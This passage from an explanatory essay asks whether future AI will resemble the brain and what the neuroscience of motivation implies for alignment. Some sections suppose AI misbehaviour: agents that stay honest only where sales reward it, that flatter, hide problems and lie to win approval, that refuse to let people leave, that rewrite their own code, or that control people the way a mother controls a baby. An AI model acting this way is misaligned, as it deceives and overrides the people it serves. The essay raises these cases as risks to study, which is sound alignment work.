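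Research effort may be a better unit than calendar years, though. Alexander notes that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, which makes him think progress will be faster than Lindy's Law predicts. If the total research effort ever made doubled every five years (an invented figure), the next five years would add roughly as much effort as all the years since the 1950s. Applying the rule to effort since then would give a 50% chance of a breakthrough within five years and 75% within ten. But most of that effort goes into language models and not into finding a replacement, so this estimate is probably too generous to Byrnes.

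There is also little history to check the rule against, because multi-layer networks, deep learning and the transformer give us only two completed gaps, one of 43 years and one of 7. People also don't always notice a breakthrough when it happens. Few researchers in 2018 knew that the transformer had started a new era, and its successor may already be described in an obscure paper.

Alexander also thinks laboratories won't risk a new approach while bigger language models keep getting better. If progress stalled, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, and then improvement would resume at its old rate. The transformer took five years to produce ChatGPT, but he thinks companies spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists. Byrnes instead expects the new algorithm to come from people experimenting with toy models outside the race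 to scale, and to bring a sudden jump.

The formula doesn't depend on what the next paradigm is like. Deep learning borrowed the artificial neuron from biology, at least loosely, but the transformer was arguably a step away from the brain. Alexander does expect a general AI to use neural networks and deep learning, because the brain is a neural network and deep learning seems a reasonable way to imitate its learning on a computer. Using them would make an AI much less brain-like than having the four features would.

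### Language models with more of a brain

Some researchers think developers will add human-like abilities to language models until the combination is capable enough to be dangerous. A computational neuroscientist who spent 23 years in O'Reilly's laboratory before turning to alignment puts the probability of this at between 50% and 90%, but acknowledges that something like Byrnes's scenario could happen first.

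On this view, today's models resemble the parts of the cortex that handle language, but they lack several other systems that people use to think. One is the lasting memory that the hippocampus supports. Another is executive function, the ability to hold a goal in mind, plan and decide what to think about next. A third is the ability to notice when one is unsure or has made a mistake. Programming assistants already have crude versions of some of these, such as notes and lists of remaining tasks.

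The same researcher predicted in 2023 that simple programs wrapped around a language model would soon make it a capable agent. He now says he was largely wrong about the speed and order of events. Early attempts such as AutoGPT didn't quickly become useful. But he was right that models would improve by reasoning in explicit steps.

Byrnes doubts that adding copies of brain parts to a language model would achieve much. He thinks the cortex is the essential part, and that the other parts are either irrelevant to language models or use tricks engineers already know, such as temporal-difference learning. Companies still have a strong reason to keep trying, because customers pay for agents that remember and plan.

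A language model with lasting memory and good planning would be only partly brain-like. It could learn continually and might use a world model, but it would still get most of its ability from imitation, and nothing in this proposal gives it drives. The difference premise would be less true of it than of a 2024 chatbot, mainly in memory and planning.

### The record of 2026

The best general measure of AI capabilities suggests that language models are still improving, which gives companies less reason to look for an alternative. This measure is the Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from the results of many tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score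 of 167. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra.

This is a problem for anyone who predicted a plateau, but less so for Byrnes, who says that language models lack a kind of long-term "figuring things out" that people can do. An index made of tests with known answers may not measure this at all. But he admits that he finds it hard to predict from this supposed limit what future language models will fail to do. He is confident that they won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, but they could improve a great deal without proving him wrong about that.

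Mathematics provides a closer test. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports that the manuscripts include a result about where the Riemann zeta function can't equal zero, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

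Byrnes had explained before this release why such results impress him less than they impress others. In the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), he compares two ways of learning something new. A teenager who takes her first number theory class and later becomes an expert will write notes that her younger self couldn't have understood. Someone who hears a stranger's name also learns something new, but needs no new concepts to understand it. Byrnes thinks mathematicians learn from language models' proofs in the second way, because they can understand the proofs with concepts they already have. AlphaZero, by contrast, went past centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of 72 hours.

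A reader argued to Byrnes that mathematical discoveries very often consist of one small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. Byrnes replied that this is true only of small enough steps. Another reader then pointed out that Go is unlike most fields, so AlphaZero sets an unfair standard.

Byrnes also explains how a model can seem to make a leap when it hasn't. Suppose that a proof takes 20 steps, and a pretrained model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice never. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per step to 95%, the model succeeds 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36%. Byrnes says that this isn't a new way of solving the problem, since the pretrained model could already take every step. The distinction wouldn't matter to a mathematician who only wanted the proof, but Byrnes's reading supports the disanalogy objection's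 difference premise, because it implies that the ideas come from imitation and reward only guides the choice among them.

The manuscripts make it very hard to argue that language models can't produce original mathematics. They don't settle whether the models form new concepts, because Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether its ideas are new. Better evidence would be new definitions that mathematicians had to study to follow the proofs and then started using in their own work. It will take mathematicians a while to find out whether the manuscripts contain such definitions. Meanwhile, the argument that these are all small increments gets somewhat weaker with every hundred manuscripts, since enough small increments can add up to a new field.

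The companies also publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) claims that its systems can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

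An independent test was less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This fits Byrnes's belief that language models are research tools, like a good code library, and won't discover the new paradigm by themselves. But the test covered only two papers, and the companies' figures changed a great deal in six months.

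Automated research could speed up progress on either language models or brain-like AI. Companies will naturally ask for improvements to language models first, but automated research would also make unusual ideas easier to test. Byrnes says he doesn't much care whether humans or language models discover how to build brain-like AI, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards.

### What experts expect

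In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) on the future of AI research, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Commentators often cite this result against language models, usually shortening it to the claim that three-quarters of experts think language models won't lead to general intelligence.

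The survey's question differed from this section's in two ways. It asked about "current AI approaches", which include more than language models, and about "scaling up", which is only part of what developers do. A researcher who expected a language model with lasting memory to become generally intelligent could honestly have answered "very unlikely". The survey also didn't ask what would come next, so it gives no evidence on whether a successor would resemble the brain, and it came out before any of the 2026 results.

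In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when artificial general intelligence would arrive. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it exists and, if so, expected this around 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047. To qualify, an AI has to outperform all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The institute has said that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

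Byrnes guesses that over 95% of people in AI safety expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence, whereas the AAAI survey points the other way. The two groups do different work and were asked different questions, and nobody seems to have asked either group directly about brain-like AI. Expert opinion is therefore useful for estimating how much time is left, but it is of very little use for predicting what, if anything, will come after language models.

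### Putting numbers on the forecast

For the forecast to come true, something has to displace language models before they become powerful enough to do the worst damage, and that successor has to be brain-like. The chance of both is a product:

chance of a brain-like successor in time = chance of displacement in time × chance that the successor is brain-like

How long a successor has to arrive depends on how fast language models improve. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that were the deadline, Lindy's Law, counting from the transformer, would give a successor only about a 14% chance of arriving in the remaining year and a half, compared with 73% if the deadline were 2050. People who expect AI to progress slowly therefore have more reason to take the forecast seriously than people who expect superintelligence in a few years.

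The percentages in this table are illustrative, and nobody has published them as estimates.

| Assumptions | Displacement in time | Successor is brain-like | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Confident | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The sceptical row is for someone who believes the companies' timetables and thinks engineers will keep preferring whatever scales. The middle row uses a deadline of about ten years, for which Lindy's Law gives 53%. It follows Greenblatt in putting the chance of a brain-like successor below half. The confident row is close to Byrnes's position, although he doesn't give these figures.

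Becoming certain that language models will fail raises the middle row's result only to 40%. Arguments about the limits of language models, which take up most of this debate, can't raise it further. The rest depends on which proposals are ready when companies start looking for alternatives, and only some of those proposals are built around reward.

The two chances also aren't independent. If language models stalled tomorrow, companies would probably try something similar, whereas a twenty-year search would give neuroscientists more time to work out what the cortex does. A late successor is therefore more likely than an early one to be brain-like, but also more likely to come after language models have reached the dangerous level.

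The table counts every future in which language models survive as a failure of the forecast, which is too strict if they acquire lasting memory and better planning. In the middle row, the forecast fails in 80% of cases, because language models either survive or give way to something unlike a brain. If half of those cases involved a language model that kept learning on the job, there would be a 40% chance of AI with a brain-like memory but without brain-like drives, twice the 20% chance that the full forecast comes true.

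## If AI becomes brain-like, how much of the neuroscience of motivation would apply?

If the full forecast comes true, companies will sell general-purpose agents that learn from reward while they work, plan with world models and have a built-in reward function. The disanalogy objection's difference premise would then be false of how these agents learn. But people's motives also depend on things other than their learning algorithm, and an agent could share only some of those things. The table separates four layers of human motivation.

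| Layer | Example in a person | Would a brain-like AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| How reward trains behaviour | Avoiding a hot stove after one burn | Yes, by default |
| How innate signals attach to learned concepts | Shame at a mistake in front of an admired scientist | It would need some method, but the brain's own method only if designers copied it |
| Which drives the agent has | Hunger, loneliness, compassion | Only if designers copied them |
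| Childhood and society | Growing up in a family, then living among equals | Only if designers arranged it, and then only in part |

### How reward trains behaviour

Findings about learning from reward should carry over best, because they describe an algorithm that the agent would share with the brain. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so came to seem good in itself. A brain that never stops learning will soon unlearn a desire that no longer predicts reward.

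If a company rewards an agent for honesty for a year before release, then lets it learn on the job from sales figures, the company should expect the agent to stay honest mainly where honesty increases sales. A language model with frozen weights doesn't have this problem.

Engineers already know most of this, though, because AI textbooks have taught temporal-difference learning for decades. So they have the least need for the neuroscience that is most certain to apply. Neuroscientists could still help with things that textbook agents don't do, such as the salt-deprived rats' sudden interest in a lever they had avoided. If the successor to language models followed LeCun's design, which learns mostly by prediction, even these findings would apply less.

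### How drives attach to learned concepts

Byrnes explains the brain's method with the example of a big spider. When a person sees the spider, their brainstem detects it and responds with a negative reward. The brainstem can't detect a spider that the person only has good reason to believe is behind the sofa. At first the person fears the hidden spider too, because the two situations have a lot in common. But no punishment follows when the spider is out of sight, so an ordinary reward learner would soon learn that hidden spiders are harmless. It would also learn to close its eyes when it sees one.

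Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this because thought assessors act before the reward signal. An assessor that has learned to predict the spider alarm can set it off when the person thinks of the hidden spider. This produces a real negative reward, so the fear lasts. The same arrangement lets people get rewards just by thinking. For example, someone may feel pleased when she realises, an hour after a confusing conversation, that an important person was complimenting her.

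Byrnes says that most reinforcement learning in AI doesn't work like this. The Asterisk essay argues that any brain-like AI that used learned concepts would need something like thought assessors. It would certainly need some way to reward things that nobody has labelled, but engineers have other ways to do that. One is the network that scores answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It learns from people's judgements instead of innate alarms, so research on the striatum would be little help in understanding how it goes wrong.

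A 2012 computer model shows how little an innate signal needs to contain. Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman assumed that babies are born able to notice when one thing makes another move. The mover is usually a hand, so this cue can teach a baby to recognise hands. If the baby also has an innate face detector, and assumes that eyes tend to look towards hands, it can learn to tell where people are looking. Engineers could build similar cues into an AI without copying any drive.

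### Which drives are innate?

The best evidence that some social motives are innate comes from animals.

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard studied loneliness in mice. Mice that have been alone seek company and interact more than usual when reunited with others, much as a hungry animal eats more. The researchers found two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, one active during isolation and the other during reunion, that appear to control the need for company and its satisfaction. The mice needed touch to satisfy this need. David Anderson's group at Caltech found a circuit with different hypothalamic neurons that combines an animal's internal state with social contact to control mating.

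These results suggest that learning that company is useful is not the only reason animals find it rewarding. But needing company is different from caring about one's companions. An AI with a copy of this circuit would want people around, and it could satisfy that desire by refusing to let them leave.

In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues measured which genes were active in individual cell nuclei across the whole mouse brain and mapped where each type of cell lay. They found many cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which suggests that copying human drives would be laborious. The atlas doesn't show what those cells do, however, and many of them must help control breathing, temperature and blood pressure.

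Songbirds provide evidence that the social setting can change what an animal finds rewarding. When a young male practises alone, his dopamine neurons signal how closely each note matches his tutor's song. Experimenters can test this by playing noise over a note so that the bird hears a mistake. When he sings to a female, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so he performs the song as he has learned it. Recordings by Andrea Roeser, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues showed that during courtship the dopamine signal responded to the female's calls instead of to mistakes in his song.

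This is far from human conscience, but it shows a brain changing its own reward function depending on who is listening. Reward functions designed by engineers seldom change in this way.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a mechanism for human kindness that would use drives of this kind, a single "compassion / spite circuit". Suppose a man sees that his friend Ana is miserable. On Byrnes's account, five things happen.

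1. Innate detectors in his brainstem respond to her face or voice and switch on a signal that he is thinking of another person. A thought assessor learns to predict this signal, so it can also come on when Ana is somewhere else.
2. The signal briefly turns his attention away from the sensations of his own body. For a fraction of a second, the feelings active in his cortex are the ones he associates with Ana.
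3. A thought assessor that learned to recognise his own misery responds to these feelings too. It doesn't learn anything at that moment, since otherwise it would come to treat other people's feelings as false alarms.
4. His steering subsystem receives both signals at once, and the combination means that someone else seems miserable.
5. Two further quantities turn this into reward. A setting that runs from friend to enemy decides whether her misery feels bad or good to him. His arousal, or alertness, is higher when the encounter matters more to him, and it makes the reward larger.

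A simplified formula captures the last step:

social reward = arousal × friend–enemy setting × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose Ana's apparent pleasure is −2, the friend setting is +1 and the man's arousal is 1. His reward is −2, so he wants to cheer her up. If she were also his boss, his arousal might be 3 and his reward −6. If he saw her as an enemy, with his arousal still at 1, the setting would be −1 and her misery would give him a reward of +2. The numbers are invented, but they follow Byrnes's comparison between a neighbour and a boss, both of whom he likes.

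The circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, calls out to the man or turns to face him. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about him, so he often comes to want people to feel good about him in particular. Byrnes therefore divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
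|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want my friends to be happy | Approval Reward: I want my friends to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want my enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick fights with my enemies |

Sympathy Reward makes people want to relieve suffering, but also to stop noticing it. The man's unpleasant feeling goes away if he helps Ana, but also if he avoids looking at her, persuades himself that she is fine, or starts to see her as an enemy or as less than a person. Byrnes thinks this helps explain why people dehumanise others. The reward can also encourage people to make someone happy against her wishes, for example by slipping an antidepressant into her drink. Sympathy Reward resembles the drive Byrnes criticised in LeCun's design, which might lead a robot to keep people on heroin.

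He thinks people mostly resist such ideas because of Approval Reward, the subject of *Social drives 2* (2025). Someone who cares what her friends think doesn't want to be a person who drugs them. Approval Reward also makes people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire. For instance, a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds and ignores the norms of 40-year-olds.

Because people can get rewards by thinking, they can enjoy approval that nobody has given. Byrnes guesses that a typical person briefly imagines how he looks to others perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that this produces pride. This is relevant to alignment because pride can restrain someone who is alone. Byrnes thinks it discourages people at least slightly from breaking norms in secret, although he also gives reasons why people who are sure they won't be caught break norms anyway.

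Approval Reward would have obvious drawbacks in an AI. It encourages people to flatter, hide problems and lie, and it leads the powerful to surround themselves with admirers. The effects would depend heavily on what the AI took pride in. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes distinguishes two ways people come to take pride in something. A girl might take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses because older children she admires do, or because she loves the films so much that her knowledge becomes part of how she sees herself. He thinks the second route motivates some people to find and share the truth, a motivation he may want in an AI.

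### How much of this is conjecture?

Byrnes has no doubt about innate detectors or thought assessors, though thought assessors are still unconfirmed. He feels "pretty good" about his account of how attention lets a person read someone else's feelings, but calls the specific social circuits much more speculative. Nobody has found the neurons for the friend–enemy setting, but he guesses that they are two groups in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, because the neurons for hunger and fullness do.

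In the discussion of *Social drives 1*, one reader asked why a person can admire a rival's courage or feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier, feelings that don't easily fit the setting. Byrnes suggested to another reader that people can switch rapidly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what they are paying attention to. That could explain compassion for the wounded soldier, but it could also explain almost any mixture of feelings, which makes the theory harder to test.

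Some experiments suggest that rats have something like compassion. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes considers this behavior consistent with his circuit but admits that it might have a simpler cause, such as a reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak. An AI with that simpler drive might learn to produce recordings of happy squeaks.

The theory is also still changing. Byrnes used to think people want someone's approval in proportion to how much they admire that person. He now thinks it depends on how important the encounter feels, so even approval from a boss they only mildly like can have a strong effect. In June 2026 he added a note to his earlier essay *Valence & Liking / Admiring* telling readers they probably shouldn't bother with it.

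Neuroscientists could test parts of the theory. Byrnes suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing which cells receive its output, and studying each as a candidate for the signal that one is thinking of another person. He expects a complete wiring map of a mouse brain, which would help, could be ready within years. So far, the best-located social circuits control needs such as company and mating. Nobody has located the kind of circuit that alignment researchers would most like to copy, one that makes an animal value another's welfare for its own sake.

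### Would a good upbringing be enough?

If nobody knows how to copy human drives into an AI, raising it in a loving family may not be enough. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes notes that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that the stories often end in terrible injuries. These animals' brains learn in much the same way as ours, so they presumably turn out differently because they find different things rewarding. He also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a machine that wants only paperclips will still want only paperclips after being raised by kind parents. Children respond to kindness because they are born with dispositions to do so.

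Continual learning makes an AI's early training even less important. Parents can shape how a child behaves at home, but children who move to a distant city often find that other habits suit them better. Byrnes expects the same of an agent that keeps learning after release. Habits shaped by its drives and environment would gradually replace those its developers taught it.

Byrnes thinks childhood matters to some degree. People from very different cultures disagree about how to live, and severe neglect in infancy does lasting harm. An AI might also take irreversible actions early on, or rewrite its own code so that its first desires became permanent. Jilk and colleagues proposed in 2017 that designers should copy human social instincts first and then raise the AI in a family. Byrnes thinks a family upbringing would probably work but is a bit sceptical that it is necessary.

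Some psychologists would give society a larger role than Byrnes does. On the usual account, people inherit mental mechanisms that evolved specifically for learning and following norms. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues instead that people acquire much of this ability from their culture. Byrnes's theory lies between the two, because it includes an innate reward for approval but no innate norms. If Heyes is right, an AI with a perfect copy of the human hypothalamus might still lack much of what makes people cooperate, and designers would need to copy a good deal of human society too.

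### The objection's second form

The four layers allow a version of the disanalogy objection that the forecast doesn't refute, because this version grants that future AI will learn as brains do.

- People care about one another mainly because of their innate drives and, perhaps, their upbringing.
- A brain-like AI would get its learning algorithm by default, but not human drives or a human upbringing.
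- So a brain-like learner with an arbitrary reward is unlike a human in just the respect that matters, and research on human kindness can't tell anyone how it will behave.

Byrnes accepts the first two steps and expects callousness by default, and his account of sociopathy gives a human example. He suggests that many people who fit the popular idea of a sociopath have unusually low arousal. In his theory, arousal multiplies social rewards but not hunger or most other drives, so these people have normal appetites but very weak Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. If he is right, low arousal alone can remove most of a person's conscience without making him less intelligent, even though he grew up in the same society as everyone else. An agent that received reward only for profit would not have even weak versions of these social rewards.

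He resists the conclusion because engineers can choose the reward. Research on compassion gives an engineer little help in predicting what an agent that learns from sales figures will do. But if she wants to know what the agent should learn from instead, people are the best example she has. Some people turn out kind and wise, so at least one combination of reward function and experience can produce kindness in a learner of this type.

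Under the relevance premise, neuroscience can guide alignment only where an AI shares the brain's mechanisms. The second form of the objection is that a brain-like AI won't share the brain's social mechanisms. Byrnes replies that designers could build them in. The forecast then matters because a brain-like agent would have somewhere to put these mechanisms, which would make them easier to add. But this helps only designers who know how to write human drives and want to do so.

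### Two plans for a brain-like AI

Byrnes describes two ways of making such an agent safe, and they need different amounts of neuroscience.

In the plan he calls "controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence), designers choose a goal and build the AI to want it. The goal might be to do whatever its user asks, or to design a better solar cell without causing a disaster. Designers might reward the agent while it is thinking about that goal, and use interpretability tools to check what it has learned. They would need to understand how reward creates desires and how desires attach to concepts, but they would not need to understand human compassion.

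The "social-instinct AGI" plan uses all four layers. Designers would work out the innate drives behind human kindness, remove the ones they don't like, and install the rest in the AI. They would trust the AI because they understood the process that produced its goals, and wouldn't need to know the exact goals in advance, much as people trust a friend without knowing everything she wants.

Byrnes thinks researchers should work on both plans. Nature contains no example of a controlled AGI, so building one may be impossible, whereas humans are a precedent for the other plan. Designers could also combine the two, for instance by adding social instincts to a controlled AI in case it behaved in a wildly unexpected way.

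By the end of 2025 he saw the plans as two ends of a spectrum, with severe problems at both. Under the first, the agent keeps learning after its designers have given it a goal, and new concepts may change what the goal means to it. "Being helpful" is clear enough in everyday cases, but an agent that can reshape the world will meet cases where nobody is sure what counts as help. Goals planted this way would also give the agent a kind of motivation that no animal has had.

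The second plan is hard to carry out because designers may not be able to include some drives without others. They would presumably want compassion without spite, and on Byrnes's theory they could fix the friend–enemy setting at friend. But the circuit recognises other people's feelings using assessors that learned from one's own, so an AI that never felt anger might be unable to recognise it in others. Byrnes suspects, reluctantly, that designers might have to include spite at a very low level, perhaps only during training. He also doubts that neuroscientists will work out every circuit, and hopes that understanding perhaps 20% of them would account for 80% of human social behaviour. The resulting AI would have only some human drives, in a combination no human has ever had.

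### A maternal instinct

The neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton has proposed copying the maternal instinct of mammals. He has become more optimistic about alignment because this instinct lets a baby strongly control a mother who is far more intelligent and powerful than it is, and people could be in the baby's position with a superintelligence. The Asterisk essayist finds the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks Byrnes's theory could turn it into a speculative research programme.

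Evolutionary history gives some support to looking for the origins of compassion in parental care. In Scientific American's *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side*, the psychologist Paul Gilbert argues that animals that invest in a few offspring evolved ways to notice an infant's distress and work out what to do about it. He argues that these mechanisms later became part of other relationships, so people now care for friends and even strangers.

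Neuroscientists have also made progress in understanding parental care. In 2014 Dulac's laboratory reported that mice need a group of neurons in the hypothalamus for normal parental behaviour. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups, but when the researchers activated these neurons, the males groomed the pups instead. These neurons come closer than the loneliness circuit to what Hinton wants, because they lead an animal to look after another.

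Grooming a pup doesn't show that a mouse cares how the pup feels, though, and mothers in many species abandon or kill their young when food is short. A devoted human mother still decides when her baby sleeps and what it eats, and stops it from doing things she thinks are dangerous, even when the baby objects. People who hope to stay in charge of their own future might not want an AI to treat them this way permanently. A human mother also expects her child to grow up and make its own decisions, and designers would have to find some equivalent for an AI.

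### From humans to a superintelligence

Byrnes thinks designers almost certainly won't be able to predict an AI's behaviour just by looking at how people behave. An AI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and it might have ten times as many artificial neurons as a human brain could hold. These differences weaken the precedent of human kindness, which would be most convincing if an AI resembled people in every respect. Designers would need a theory of how each drive combines with experience to produce moral feelings, so that they could work out what happens when the drive or the experience changes. Byrnes says the textbook containing this theory has not been written yet.

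Higher intelligence might not make an AI kinder. Byrnes contrasts Emmy Noether, a brilliant mathematician and by all accounts a good person, with William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor whom Byrnes despises. Even if smarter people tended to be kinder, he would hesitate to assume that this held far beyond human intelligence.

Byrnes shares the Asterisk essayist's worry that knowledge of human steering might not carry over to a superintelligence. He thinks human social instincts may have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed, lives among other people and can't overpower them all. Approval Reward, for example, keeps a person honest partly because her friends can find out what she did and leave. An AI that could deceive everyone, or choose whom to listen to, could get approval however it behaved, like a ruler surrounded by flatterers. Byrnes also expects competition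 to favour AIs with more selfish versions of these drives, even if the first designers chose generous ones.

Neuroscientists could learn part of the missing theory from animals. The Asterisk essay suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts, which might reveal how a change in a drive changes behaviour. Studying how these drives work in a creature far more powerful than those around it would be much harder. The nearest example is probably how people treat other animals, and it isn't very reassuring, because many people with ordinary compassion love their dogs but buy eggs from hens that spend their lives in cages.

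## What should alignment researchers do while the forecast is unsettled?

To make a brain-like AI kind, its designers would need a theory of drives and experience that nobody has written. Neuroscientists would probably take many years to work it out. Alignment researchers have to decide how much effort to put into this theory before anyone knows whether engineers will ever build a brain-like AI.

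### The case for starting now

In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes gives two reasons for not working on language models. His "diplomatic" answer is that nobody knows what form general AI will take, so researchers should work on a range of possibilities, and far too few work on the brain-like one. His "undiplomatic" answer is that he expects language models to level off. The first reason is enough for someone who is unsure about the forecast.

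Byrnes's guess that over 95% of the field is betting on language models rests partly on a small test described in a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*. He scrolled through 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers post their work, before he found one that neither concerned today's language models nor assumed that they would grow into superintelligence. Funding is a better measure. He cites a tally of about $150 million a year for AI safety as of 2024, and thinks technical alignment research unrelated to language models probably gets well under 1% of it, or less than $1.5 million. Even in the sceptical illustration in an earlier section, brain-like AI had a 3% chance of arriving in time. Funding needn't match probability, because some problems are too hard for more money to help, but a share this small is difficult to justify unless the work is nearly hopeless.

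The argument from timing depends on Byrnes's view that a new paradigm would mature within two years. He also doubts that developers would release early versions, because training would be cheap enough that they would feel little pressure to earn revenue, and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the model than preparing it for customers. Alignment researchers would then not have years to learn from the new AIs' mistakes, as they have had with chatbots. They also couldn't rely on the new AIs to do the alignment research. Byrnes expects that by the time those AIs were good enough to help, inventing superintelligence would be easier for them than solving alignment, because it would take only a little more iteration, while alignment would need new concepts.

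If Greenblatt is right that weaker versions of brain-like AI will come first and run on huge clusters, researchers will have more than a year to study them. That would weaken the case for starting now, but a year is still a short time to develop a theory that neuroscientists have barely begun.

Byrnes also explains how essays written today could affect AI built much later. He expects developers to keep correcting the reward function by trial and error until AI becomes capable enough that this stops working. If they notice in time, they may search the literature for a better reward function, and he wants them to find one. He doesn't think it matters much whether this happens in 5 years or 25, since people routinely plan that far ahead for infrastructure and climate change.

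### The case for staying with language models

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, says that the risks of frontier AI "are no longer hypothetical". Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can break into computer networks by itself, faster and more reliably than most human specialists. Making such a model safer now protects people this year.

Byrnes calls the world before the paradigm shift a lesser problem, and one that most alignment researchers are already working on. His second point is stronger. It gives the next researcher a reason to work on brain-like AI, but it would no longer be a good reason if a large part of the field did the same.

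Another objection is that language models may soon do the research themselves. Byrnes groups them with search engines and programming tools, and at the end of 2025 he was using them mainly to find typos and unexplained jargon in his drafts. Figures that AI companies published in 2026 make his view harder to share. But even if an automated researcher could soon read the whole literature on the hypothalamus in an afternoon, it would still have to wait for microscopes to scan brains and for mice to grow up. That is a reason to start the slow experiments now and leave some of the theory for later, which is nearly the opposite of how Byrnes spends his time.

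His experience gives some support to the objection that work on an uninvented design may miss its target. He describes his neuroscience research in 2024 as zipping down a street, and his attempt to apply it to alignment in 2025 as wading through waist-deep mud. He explains that neuroscientists can consult many existing experiments and know that their questions have answers, while researchers trying to align an AI that doesn't exist have neither advantage. For 2026, he planned to make progress on either a solution or a proof that there isn't one.

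Some of this work would still be useful if the guess about the design were wrong, however. Research on what an agent should find rewarding would apply to any powerful agent that learns mainly from reward, including the ones Silver hopes to build, whether or not its algorithm resembled the cortex. Research on the human compassion circuit would depend much more on the guess being right. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, funds mainstream alignment research and also warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on later ones. It gives this as a reason for its Alignment Project, which has announced its first 60 grants and a total of £27 million in support. This warning supports hedging in general but doesn't single out brain-like AI.

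### The roadmap

The 2024 survey by Mineault and colleagues is the most detailed account of what neuroscientists could do for AI safety. It evaluates eight proposals and favours those that would improve safety without making AI much more capable. The survey groups the proposals by the aspect of safety they serve, so the last column of this table is inferred from how each proposal would work.

| Proposal | What researchers would do | Would it help with current models? |
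|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the senses | Copy what makes animal perception hard to fool | Yes |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Train a model's internal representations to resemble people's | Yes |
| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Analyse artificial networks with tools developed for brains | Yes |
| Build better cognitive architectures | Scale up probabilistic models of human reasoning | Partly, in combination with them |
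| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Train agents on challenges like those that shaped animals | Little; it suits agents that learn from experience |
| Infer the brain's loss and reward functions | Work out what the brain is trained to do and what it finds rewarding | Little; it suits agents with a built-in reward |
| Build embodied digital twins | Train a model on an animal's brain activity and behaviour, and give it a simulated body | Little; the result is a separate system |
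| Build biophysically detailed models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and the properties of its cells | Little; the result is a separate system |

Only the curriculum and the reward functions depend much on the forecast, and the reward functions matter most to the disanalogy objection. The two simulation proposals would produce a brain-like system directly, regardless of what AI companies do.

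Methods from neuroscience have already helped interpretability research. Researchers studying an image classifier suspected that certain units detected curves, so they tested those units as physiologists test cells in the visual cortex, by showing them curves at many angles and plotting the responses. They then built a curve-detecting circuit by hand that reproduced the main findings. But much of neuroscientists' skill lies in coping with noisy, partial recordings, which is less useful for artificial networks because engineers can read every number in them exactly. Mineault and colleagues accept that AI researchers may already have absorbed many of the useful ideas from neuroscience.

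Inferring reward functions is much harder. In one approach, researchers train many artificial networks on different objectives and look for the one whose activity best matches the brain's, hoping that the brain has a similar objective. The best scores on one set of these comparisons, for vision, had barely changed in six years. In another study, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke no German, so a good match evidently doesn't identify the brain's objective.

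Another approach would work backwards from dopamine. Rearranging the formula for the reward prediction error gives

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

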